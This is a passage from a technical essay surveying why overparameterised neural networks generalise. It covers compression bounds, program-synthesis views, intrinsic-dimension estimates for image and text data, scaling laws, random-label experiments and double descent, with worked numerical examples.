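A model that compresses to C bits can have a P(h) of about 2⁻ᶜ. Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 images compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new images is at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. If the classifier has instead memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes, storing them takes about 166,000 bits. The added term then exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee is worthless. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, so the same architecture can have a guarantee when trained on real labels and none when trained on shuffled ones. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues that used this approach to put an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

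The theorem explains why a compressible fit generalises, but not why training produces one. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks end up more compressible and calls the reason an open question. The guarantee also covers only new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so two models could both satisfy it and still give completely different outputs for off-manifold inputs.

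Soft biases still let the data determine much of what a network learns. Engineers design convolutional networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in an image, while vision transformers have no such rule built in. Wilson reports that trained vision transformers can respect this symmetry better than convolutional networks do, partly because small sampling errors break it in convolutional networks. The transformers learned from training a property that engineers had tried to build into convolutional networks, much as Chollet or Betker would expect.

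### The network as a collection of procedures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights how it arrives at its answers. They look for features, which are intermediate quantities the network computes, such as the presence of an edge in an image, and for circuits, which are groups of connected features that together do a recognisable job. Furman's essay sets out the case that such findings reflect what deep learning does in general. He calls the process program synthesis, by which he means a search for a simple program that explains the data.

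Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. His claim is about what training adds, since every network is already a program in the trivial sense that a computer can run it. He compares the architecture to a type of chip manufactured as a generic grid of logic components, which an engineer then configures into a particular circuit. The learned weights correspond to that configuration.

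A lookup table that shows whether a string of 20 zeros and ones contains an even number of ones needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries. A procedure can instead repeat one small operation for each digit, switching its running answer between "even" and "odd" whenever the digit is a one. Both compute the same function on strings of 20 digits, so they can't be told apart by their surfaces alone. Furman would call them different programs, because for him a program is the mechanism as well as the function it computes. He makes the same point with a network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic.

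If training includes only half of the strings, a table filled in from them has no answers for the other half, while the procedure still works for all of them. Blending nearby examples would be worse than guessing, because changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a string's closest neighbours all have the opposite label.

Furman also attributes networks' ability to avoid exponential growth in difficulty with the ambient dimension of their inputs to compositionality, rather than to the low intrinsic dimension of the data, as in the manifold picture. Compositionality means that a task breaks down into small, reusable steps. He cites theorems about functions that a deep network can represent with a moderate number of parameters but a shallow one only with exponentially many. These functions tend to need step-by-step computation. As he acknowledges, many of them are artificial, and the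 theorems don't prove that natural tasks have the same structure.

Every procedure still traces out a surface, as a defender of the surface picture can reply, but the training points don't determine how that surface continues beyond them. If Furman is right, the mechanism predicts that continuation better than the nearby examples do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise attribute differences in generalisation to differences in internal algorithms. They expect these algorithms to be untidy, often more like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb than like software written by a person.

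Furman admits two large gaps. First, programs are discrete while weights vary continuously, so there is no obvious point at which one program turns into another as the weights change. Second, nobody has explained how gradient descent could search efficiently among programs, when the known methods for ideal program search take exponential time or worse. Furman notes that tasks like the even-or-odd task are easy for a Bayesian learner but hard for gradient descent, so the existence of a short procedure doesn't mean that training will find it.

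The evidence is also uneven. Furman says that researchers have very rarely read a network's algorithm cleanly and completely. He compares them to neuroscientists probing a microprocessor one transistor at a time, who would see a mess even though the chip runs well-organised software. The comparison explains why a network running a real program might look messy, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a network with no program would look messy too. Testing predictions about how a network behaves on new inputs would be better than checking whether its internals look tidy.

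### Five points of disagreement

The manifold picture, the inductive-bias view and the procedures view lead to different answers to five questions.

1. Do natural data lie on or near low-dimensional manifolds? The manifold picture depends on it. The inductive-bias view requires only that fairly simple functions fit the data. Procedures can work on data that fill their whole space, as the strings of 20 digits do.

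2. Why can a model with spare parameters generalise? Chollet's answer is the structure of the data, together with stopping training in time. Wilson and Mingard add a preference for simple functions that operates even among exact fits. Furman's answer is that a short program explains real data better than a long list of memorised cases.

3. Do the same data produce the same model? Betker says yes, for large networks trained long enough. If inductive bias picks the fit, agreement should last only as long as the learners share a bias or have enough data to override it. On the procedures view, separate networks may settle on the same efficient program, but two programs can also agree on every training example and differ elsewhere.

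4. Is generalisation interpolation between examples? Chollet says that it is, along the manifold. A network that has learned a procedure could give correct answers where blending its neighbours would fail.

5. Can anyone predict what a change to the training data will do? Pope expects a behaviour to become stronger roughly as the data that demonstrate it grow. The trade-off in singular learning theory allows for long stretches in which more data change little, followed by a sudden switch. If networks learn procedures, the effect of a new example may also depend on which procedure it strengthens, and the example's position among the others may not reveal that.

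## Whether real data lie on low-dimensional manifolds

The images of the sliding, turning digit have an intrinsic dimension of three because whoever made them varied three numbers. Nobody has a list of the numbers that vary across photographs or ordinary handwriting, so researchers estimate the dimension from the examples. Different methods can give very different estimates.

### Estimating dimension from distances

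If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional shape, the number within a distance r of any one of them grows as rᵈ. Doubling r doubles the count if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a sheet, and multiplies it by eight if they fill a solid. When d is large, nearly all the points within distance r are almost r away, so a point's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance.

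Levina and Bickel's maximum likelihood estimator, a common choice, works from these distances. If Tⱼ(x) is the distance from a point x to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σⱼ log(Tₖ(x) / Tⱼ(x)) ]⁻¹,

with j running from 1 to k − 1 and log the natural logarithm. Take k = 3 and suppose the neighbours lie at distances 1, 1.5 and 2. The two logarithms are log(2/1) = 0.69 and log(2/1.5) = 0.29. Their mean is 0.49, so the estimate is 1/0.49, or about 2. If the distances were 1.8, 1.9 and 2, the mean would be 0.078 and the estimate about 13. A single point gives a very rough answer, so in practice researchers average the bracketed quantity over many points before taking the reciprocal.

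Suppose the camera now adds random noise to every pixel. Because the noise varies in many independent directions, it adds a roughly constant amount to every squared distance. If that amount is 9, the distances 1, 1.5 and 2 become 3.16, 3.35 and 3.61, and the estimated dimension rises from 2 to about 10, although the scene itself varies no more than before. If the amount is 0.01, the estimate stays at about 2.

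The estimated dimension therefore depends on the distance between the neighbours used to measure it. Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of noise, but over long distances the manifold bends and the points may become sparser. Collecting more examples brings neighbours closer together, until noise accounts for most of the distance between them and the estimate rises.

Small samples make the estimated dimension too low when the true dimension is high. Halving the distance between neighbours in d dimensions takes 2ᵈ times as many points, or over a million times as many when d is 20. With too few points, each neighbourhood covers so much of the data that its points are no longer evenly spread, though the formula requires them to be.

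Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured this error in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. (This is Phillip Pope, not the Quintin Pope who argued about possible minds.) They used a generative adversarial network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. Fixing some of those numbers at zero set a known upper limit on the dimension of the pictures. With ten free numbers, the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs were near ten. With 10,000 pictures, the estimates ranged from 20 to 32, depending on k, whether 64 or all 128 numbers were free. The pictures may have had fewer dimensions than the limit allowed, but at that sample size the estimates did not distinguish 64 free numbers from 128.

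### Measurements on images

Pope and colleagues also applied the estimator to the standard image collections of the time.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
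| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Each ImageNet picture in this study consisted of 150,528 numbers, so an intrinsic dimension of 43 would be a drastic reduction. But the experiment with generated dog pictures suggests that the true dimension may be higher than 43.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension vary with the method, even for the same images. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated 21 dimensions using maximum likelihood with k = 5, and 7, 11 and 96 using three other methods. They preferred maximum likelihood because it had done best on generated images whose dimension had a known upper bound.

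A later method gives much higher figures. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, trained a diffusion model on each dataset and used it to produce many slightly altered copies of an image. For each copy, the model gives a direction for removing noise, which points back towards the manifold. The number of independent directions among these is the number of dimensions that lead off the manifold, and subtracting it from the number of pixels gives the manifold's own dimension. By this method, handwritten 1s have 66 dimensions and handwritten 2s have 120, whereas the survey mentioned earlier put 1s at 8 to 11. One class in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures with 784 pixels each, has 596.

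Scale probably explains part of the gap. The diffusion method works very close to a single image, where faint variations in stroke or shading count as much as large ones. Nearest-neighbour methods compare separate drawings in MNIST, which are much further apart. All the methods find fewer dimensions than pixels, but 596 out of 784 is hardly low-dimensional.

Even rough estimates of intrinsic dimension can be useful, because Pope and colleagues found that they track how hard the data are to learn. They trained networks to tell generated pictures of basenjis from generated pictures of beagles. When the generator had more free inputs, the networks needed more training pictures to reach the same error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels made little difference. Real datasets with higher estimated dimension were also generally harder to learn, though some switched places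 in the ordering when training sets were small. This supports Bishop and Bishop's argument that difficulty should depend more on the intrinsic dimension than on the ambient one. Low dimension is not always an advantage, however, since fitting noisy data exactly without harming predictions on new data tends to require many dimensions.

### Curvature, reach and hard manifolds

A straight wire and a tangled one are both one-dimensional, but the tangled one is much harder to reconstruct from scattered points. The difference depends partly on curvature, which measures how sharply a manifold bends, and partly on how close separate stretches of the wire come to each other.

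Reach combines the two. It is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. If a wire doubles back so that two strands run 0.2 apart, its reach is at most 0.1, however gently it bends elsewhere, because a point midway between the strands is equally close to both.

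Measuring these quantities on real photographs is even harder than measuring dimension. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) therefore built image sets of known dimension. One set, based on the older dSprites collection, shows a square, an ellipse or a heart at 16 horizontal positions, 16 vertical positions, 16 sizes and 16 angles. It contains 3 × 16⁴ = 196,608 images on three four-dimensional manifolds, one for each shape. The other set, based on COIL-20, shows 20 photographed objects varied in three ways. Because the images form a regular grid, subtracting neighbouring images shows how the manifold slopes and bends.

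On spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid, whose curvature is known exactly, this approach was far more accurate than a general-purpose estimator that did not use the grid. The true values for the images are not known, so Koulakis and Seibold checked whether the estimates settled as the grid became finer. Estimates of the manifold's volume (its length, area or higher-dimensional equivalent) were the steadiest. Curvature and reach fluctuated more, partly because a tiny rotation of a shape on a fixed grid of pixels changes the image in small jumps, so even these artificial images do not change perfectly smoothly at the finest scale.

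They also fitted manifolds to samples of n images and measured the largest distance from a true image to the fitted manifold. For methods that use flat patches, theory by Fefferman and colleagues suggests that this error shrinks roughly as (log n / n)^(1/d), where d is the manifold's dimension. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as many images in four dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty. The error of a flat-patch method on dSprites fell at close to this rate. The error of a β-VAE, a neural network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, fell at about the same rate or more slowly.

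Inside the β-VAE, the shapes' manifolds moved further apart on the way to the compressed layer, like the red and blue sheets in Chollet's analogy. But curvature rose and reach fell in the deeper layers, so each manifold became more crumpled rather than flatter. A network trained to classify might behave differently, since it doesn't have to reconstruct the images.

Kiani and colleagues proved that learning can be infeasible even when the data have a low dimension and the reach has a lower limit. Their construction uses the corners of an n-dimensional cube, each labelled by a string of n zeros and ones. A Gray code lists these strings so that each differs from the next in one digit. For three digits, one such list is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. A smooth one-dimensional curve can follow such a list past exponentially many corners without bending sharply or passing close to another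 part of itself. Its length therefore grows exponentially with n.

The labels on this curve come from small networks that perform the earlier even-or-odd task on a chosen subset of the digits. Kiani and colleagues considered algorithms, including the usual forms of gradient descent, that learn from averages over the data known only to limited precision. The number of averages that any such algorithm needs grows exponentially with a power of n. In their experiments, a network larger than the one that produced the labels learned the task when n was small but failed when n was large, even though it received fresh examples at every step.

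Limiting the manifold's volume removes the difficulty. Roughly V/εᵈ examples can cover a manifold of dimension d and moderate volume V, so that nearly every new input lies within ε of an example. If the network that generated the labels has moderate weights, its output cannot change much over that distance, and giving each new input the label of its nearest example is accurate enough. On a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 examples were enough for a low error at every ambient dimension tested. A reach that grows faster than √n, the length of the cube's diagonal, also suffices, because the manifold then has too little room to wind around.

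The theorem describes a worst case, and natural labels probably do not flip with every small step along the data. But it shows that low dimension alone does not explain successful learning. We also need some reason to think that the manifold is compact or that the labels vary slowly across it. Kiani and colleagues think real data fall between their easy and hard cases, with a dimension that varies from place to place.

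### Several manifolds instead of one

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but there is no reason why handwritten 1s and 8s should vary in the same number of ways. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. They argued that one can probably turn any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, whereas turning a 2 into an 8 would pass through images that are neither. Chollet, by contrast, regarded images between classes as ambiguous handwriting that still belongs to the manifold.

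Brown and colleagues tested for gaps in the data. A continuous function cannot split a connected region into separate pieces. If the data come in separate pieces, a generator that continuously transforms random numbers from one connected region must therefore produce some images that lie between the pieces. Training a separate generator for each piece should then work better. They compared a single generator with a set of generators, one per class, using the same total amount of computation. As a control, they also grouped the images at random instead of by class. They scored how realistic the generated images were, with lower scores being better.

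| Dataset | One generator | One per random group | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 |

Splitting by class helped on three datasets. On SVHN the scores varied too much between runs to show whether it helped, and on CIFAR-100 each generator had at most 500 training images. We would expect the improvements if the classes are disconnected, but also if a few ambiguous images formed thin bridges between them, because a generator that left out such rare images would lose very little. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single, evenly filled manifold, but it can't rule out Chollet's rare borderline digits.

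The evidence that classes have different dimensions is more direct. In every dataset except SVHN, estimates varied much more between classes than between random samples of the same class. Classes with higher estimates also tended to be harder to classify. These results are compatible with the manifold hypothesis, which allows for more than one manifold, but a single figure for "the dimension of ImageNet" obscures the differences between classes.

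### What a manifold of text would be

An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, at least before the camera rounds its brightness values, but text changes in discrete steps. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Because the list is finite, there are only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension zero in the strict mathematical sense.

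For text, "manifold" has to refer to something else. It could mean the arrangement of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a model's tokens. It could also mean the arrangement of the model's internal states after it reads many different passages, including curved arrangements that some networks use for calculations. Or it could mean the continuous quantities that text describes, such as dates or positions. In the first two cases, the claim is about a finite set of points, which may look like a smooth surface at intermediate scales but not at scales small enough to distinguish the individual points.

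In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested whether the token embeddings of four open models lie on a manifold. Fefferman and colleagues had earlier described a test for manifolds but left out the constants needed to run it. Robinson, Dey and Chiang counted how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold that is not too sharply curved, plotting the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of r gives a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against the hypothesis at that token.

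The test rejected a manifold at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at 33 to 54 tokens in the other three models. These counts alone are weak evidence, because at the threshold of one in a thousand, chance could produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 without a correction for the number of tests. But the smallest p-values, which do include a correction, were below one in a million in every model, so at least some irregularities are real. A rejection can mean either a break, such as a sharp point, or a smooth surface that bends more tightly than the test allows. Some of the irregular tokens have several meanings or grammatical roles, such as "monitor" and "affect".

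The variation in dimension is stronger evidence. At small distances, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less and a quarter had one of 531 or more, in a 768-dimensional space. The median estimate was 389 at small distances and 14 at larger ones. In Llemma, a model for mathematics, the median at small distances was 4,096, the full dimension of the space. A single smooth, low-dimensional manifold fits these embeddings badly, though a lower-dimensional structure may be visible at larger distances. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts containing irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they left testing this to future work.

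In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) estimated the dimension of representations in the layers above the embeddings. They gave 10,000 Wikipedia passages to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and recorded each layer's internal state at the last token. In all three models, the estimated dimension rose through the early layers. Earlier researchers had found similar patterns and taken them as signs that abstract concepts were forming.

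The true dimension cannot rise in this way. Almost every standard layer can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a limited factor, and a function with such a limit cannot increase the dimension of a set. The internal states for a finite collection of texts have dimension zero in every layer anyway. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimators do not track the dimension of internal states, even approximately.

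They traced the rise to how the formula calculates the estimate. In the early layers, the states for different passages move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. This brings the ratios between those distances closer to one, which raises the estimate, as the noise did in the earlier example. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the states spread over the available straight directions. The number of those directions stayed at 4,096 throughout, so it cannot explain the rise.

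Strict dimension may be the wrong standard for a finite cloud of points, however. A ribbon one millimetre wide and a kilometre long has two dimensions, but from a distance it looks like a line. If it were stretched to a hundred metres wide, it would look like a sheet, though it would still have two dimensions. A network can likewise make small differences large enough to matter without adding dimensions. Dimension estimates from a network's internal states can still describe this change if researchers report the scale and don't treat the estimate as a count of underlying variables.

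### How dimension could set the rate of improvement

With plentiful training data, a network's loss L often falls as a power of its number of parameters N, so that L ∝ N^(−α), ignoring any loss that no model can remove. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the dimension of the data determines the exponent α.

Their argument treats the manifold as a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and cuts it into smaller cubes with sides of length s. This takes N = s^(−d) small cubes. Suppose the model has a fixed number of parameters for each one and uses them to fit a flat piece of surface. Networks built from max(0, a) units do produce surfaces made of flat pieces. Over a distance s, a smooth target curves away from the best flat piece by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

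L ∝ N^(−4/d).

If the model could only assign a constant to each cube, the error would be proportional to s and the loss to N^(−2/d).

Halving the side of every cube always cuts the loss by a factor of 16, but the price depends on d.

| Dimension d | Parameters needed to cut the loss 16-fold | Loss left after doubling the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as many | 25% |
| 4 | 16 times as many | 50% |
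| 20 | about 1 million times as many | 87% |
| 53 | about 9 million billion times as many | 95% |

The same reasoning applies to training examples when the network has plenty of parameters. If n examples are spread evenly over the cube, the gaps between them are about n^(−1/d) wide. A million examples in ten dimensions still leave gaps a quarter as wide as the cube. Joining neighbouring examples with flat pieces gives a loss proportional to n^(−4/d) if the labels contain no noise. Copying the nearest example's label instead gives a loss proportional to n^(−2/d).

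Sharma and Kaplan used pairs of networks to test the version for parameters. A "teacher" with random weights and a chosen number of inputs produced the labels, and "students" of various sizes learned from them. As they varied the number of inputs, the measured dimension closely matched 4/α. They also reported supporting results from small image classifiers.

Language models fitted the formula less well. For GPT-type models α is about 0.076, which corresponds to a dimension of 53, but the dimension measured from internal states was at least 90. With d = 90 the formula gives α = 0.044, so doubling the parameters should reduce the loss by 3%, but the loss falls by about 5%. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on α, because a target with special structure can be easier to learn. For example, if a task splits into independent parts, only the part with the largest dimension should matter.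 The result is therefore consistent with the theory, but any measured dimension above 53 would be too. The dimension was also estimated from nearest-neighbour distances between internal states, a method that Schulte and Rügamer later criticised.

### Power laws without a smooth manifold

The same curve can arise when the data have no particular dimension. Suppose the data contain a long list of separate things to learn, and the ith adds i^(−(1+a)) to the loss until the model learns it. If a model with N parameters learns the first N items, the remaining loss is the sum over the rest of the list, about N^(−a)/a. With a = 0.5, this is 0.2 when N is 100 and 0.1 when N is 400. The exponent depends only on how quickly the items' contributions to the loss shrink along the list.

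The list is called the data's spectrum when its items are the directions in which the data vary and their sizes are the amounts of variation. The items could also be words or facts, whose frequencies often follow a rough power law. A list of words or facts suits text because it doesn't require a smooth path from one fact to another.

The data could also lie on a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale, like an idealised coastline. Covering the Koch curve, a standard example, takes four times as many measuring sticks when each stick is a third as long, so the curve's dimension is log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26. The cube-counting argument also works when d is not a whole number, and Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/α behaves like a fractal dimension. A power law in the loss is therefore no evidence that the data form a smooth surface.

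These explanations overlap, because smooth data of dimension d can also have a power-law spectrum whose exponent depends on d. Researchers could separate them by generating datasets with the same number of free inputs but different spectra, for instance by making some inputs affect the image much less than others. If dimension sets the scaling exponent, all the datasets should give the same exponent once the models are large enough to fit the effects of the weak inputs. If the spectrum sets it, the scaling exponents should differ over the range where the spectra differ.

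Measuring dimension at ever smaller distances would also help, given enough clean data. The estimates should settle at a whole number if the data lie on a smooth manifold, and at a constant, usually fractional, if they lie on a fractal. If the data have a long spectrum of ever weaker variations, the estimates should keep rising as the distances shrink.

Comparing individual answers across model sizes could be the easiest way to distinguish the two explanations, because an average loss curve looks the same under both. If larger models divide a manifold more finely, most answers should improve slightly with each increase in size. If they instead learn separate items in order, a few answers should change from wrong to right with each increase while most stay the same.

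## Why a model with spare parameters can still generalise

If natural data have few dimensions and their labels change smoothly, some fits to the training data will generalise. But an overparameterised network could also fit its training set exactly and be wrong about everything else. To explain why such a network generalises, we have to explain why training rarely ends at a bad fit.

### Networks that fit random labels

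In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, using the true labels in some runs and random labels in others. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs with both sets of labels. On new photographs, it scored 86% after training on true labels and 10%, no better than guessing, after training on random ones. Training on random labels took only modestly longer and required no change to the training settings. The networks could even fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception learned 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

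*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this is awkward for classical statistics. On the classical account, a model does about as well on new data as on its training data if it can express only a limited range of patterns. But a model with such a limit would have failed to fit the random labels.

Regularisation, meaning measures that discourage overfitting, doesn't fully explain why these models generalise. Inception classified 86% of test photographs correctly without weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) or random cropping of the training photographs, and using both raised its accuracy to 89%.

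In the same experiment, three networks fitted the same true labels exactly, without regularisation, but their performance on new photographs differed widely. Chollet's argument from shuffled labels leaves out this comparison.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on new photographs after true labels | Accuracy on new photographs after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 9.8% |
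| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Three fully connected hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 10.5% |

Randomising the labels lowers Inception's test accuracy by 76 points, as Chollet would expect. With the original labels, replacing Inception with the fully connected network lowers it by 33 points, even though both networks classify the same training data perfectly. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference either, since the network with the lowest test accuracy of the three has the most parameters.

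### The surface of exact fits

Fitting one example exactly puts one condition on the parameters, which normally removes one dimension from the set of possible settings. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved that if a network has m parameters, n training examples and one output, the settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension m − n in parameter space, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, so it doesn't cover max(0, a), which has a corner at zero.

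The angle-reading network described earlier had 402,433 parameters and 1,000 examples. With a smoothed activation function, its exact fits would form a surface of 401,433 dimensions, if it has any. Cooper proves that exact fits exist for certain activation functions when the last hidden layer has at least one unit per example, but this network has only 512 units in that layer. At each point of the surface, the loss curves upwards in 1,000 directions and is flat, to a first approximation, in the other 401,433. Gradient descent therefore stops somewhere on the floor of a wide valley, where every point has the same loss.

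The choice among exact fits matters because, according to *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023), most of those available to an overparameterised network do not generalise well.

### Two parameters and one example

A model with two inputs and two parameters is enough to show how training makes the choice. Let

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and suppose the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the label 2. Every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits it exactly. These settings form a line, which has one dimension, as the formula m − n predicts.

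Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, as it did for the earlier line f(x) = wx + b. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and from (1, −1) it ends at (2, 0). The endpoint also depends on the learning rule. If the learning rate for w₁ is three times that for w₂, training from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5).

| Training | Final weights | Prediction at (3, 3) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
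|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| From (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 |
| From (0, 0), with w₁ moving three times as fast | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |

The three models agree at (3, 3), which lies in the same direction from the origin as the training example, but disagree at (1, 0), which lies in a different direction. The data determine the fit in the directions in which the data vary, and the starting point and learning rule determine it in all other directions.

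Zhang and colleagues give the general version for linear models. Every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of some training input to the weights. Any part of the weights at right angles to all the training inputs therefore keeps its starting value. If training starts from zero, that part stays at zero, and the result is the exact fit whose weights have the smallest length, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, the weights (1, 1) have length 1.41 and (2, 0) have length 2.

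Small weights are a useful bias, but they don't guarantee good predictions. When Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a linear method of this kind, the smallest-weight solution had length 220 and an error of 1.2% on new digits. After they re-encoded the images with a standard filter, the length rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

The example also overstates how much the training data determine a model's predictions. A linear model that is right at (1, 1) is also right at (3, 3) if the true rule is linear. But a neural network's surface can bend between training points, so even on the manifold the network's predictions depend partly on its inductive bias, such as its tendency to learn simple functions.

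### Weights that training never changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives a different answer. The two-parameter model can have adversarial examples. If training starts at (10, −10), it ends at (11, −9), and the model still predicts 2 for the input (1, 1). At (0.9, 1.1), a short step off the data direction, it predicts 9.9 − 9.9 = 0. The model trained from (0, 0) predicts 2 at both points.

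A neural network can have weights that don't affect how it fits the training data. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every image, so their value is always zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so a weight attached to a corner pixel never moves from its random starting value. It can affect the output only if a new image has a corner pixel that isn't black.

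Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this reasoning to any data that lie in a flat subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane through the origin. They analysed networks with one hidden layer of max(0, a) units and trained only the first layer. With standard random starting weights, the slope of the output in directions off the subspace is almost certain to be at least

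√(½ · A · B),

where A is the share of hidden units that are active for the input and B is the share of input directions that lead off the subspace. For digits flattened onto 32 of their 784 directions, B is 752/784, or 0.96. If half the units are active, the slope is at least 0.49. Adding hidden units doesn't lower this figure as long as the active share stays the same. The lower the dimension of the data, the larger B becomes, so the thinness that makes data easier to learn also leaves more room for attacks.

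A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that a small change to the input will change the answer, because the surface may level off. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that, under further conditions, one direction off the subspace can flip the network's answer for many different inputs. These conditions are so severe that, with 784 pixels and 32-dimensional data, the theorem covers networks with at most three hidden units. But their experiments with larger and deeper networks showed the same pattern.

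The analysis suggests two remedies, the first of which is to start with smaller weights. When Melamed and colleagues did this in a three-layer network trained on the flattened digits, an attacker needed larger alterations off the subspace to change the answer, but alterations within the subspace worked about as well as before. The second remedy is weight decay, which shrinks the untrained part of the weights slightly at every step. If each step multiplies that part by 0.9999, less than 1% of it is left after 50,000 steps. Neither remedy helps with adversarial examples on the manifold, and Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their theorems extend to curved manifolds.

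### Double descent

Statistics textbooks describe the error on new data as a U-shaped function of a model's size. Small models miss real patterns, large ones fit accidental patterns, and the best size is in between. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the size at which a model first fits its training data exactly. The error peaked around that size and then fell again, often to below the bottom of the U, a pattern they called double descent.

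In one experiment, a model computed a chosen number of fixed random features from each image, and only the weights on those features were trained. With 10,000 MNIST digits as training data, the test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model classified no better than chance, and fell steadily as more features were added. Another experiment used networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. Ten outputs per digit make 40,000 equations, and the error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

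The two-parameter model can show why a peak occurs. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and a second training example, (1, 0.9), is added with the label 2.0 instead of 1.9. Two equations now determine the two weights, and the only exact fit has weights (2, 0). At (1, 0) it predicts 2, though the right answer is 1. The labelling error of 0.1 causes a prediction error of 1 because the two training inputs are so close together that the surface has to tilt sharply to pass through both labels.

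Adding two more inputs gives the model four parameters. One input is 0.32 for the first example and zero otherwise, and the other is 0.32 for the second example and zero otherwise. Many settings of the parameters again fit both examples exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. In this fit w₁ is about 1.05 and w₂ about 0.95, so the model predicts about 1.05 at (1, 0). It still reproduces the wrong label exactly, but it uses the last weight to do so.

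Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent in much the same way. A larger model allows more exact fits, including some with smaller weights, and fits with smaller weights tend to be smoother. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features, the weights had a scaled length of about 695. With 4,000 features, the length was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same peak in modern convolutional networks and transformers. It was most pronounced when some of the training labels were wrong. They proposed that the peak depends on a training procedure's effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no error. Training for longer raises this number, so test error can peak during training as well as with increasing model size.

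Adding training examples moves the peak towards larger models. A model with parameters to spare on a small dataset may therefore be only just large enough to fit a bigger one, and do worse when trained on it. Some of the transformers that Nakkiran and colleagues trained to translate German into English did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000. So Chollet's advice to collect more data can fail, but only for models near the peak.

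### What the horizontal axis measures

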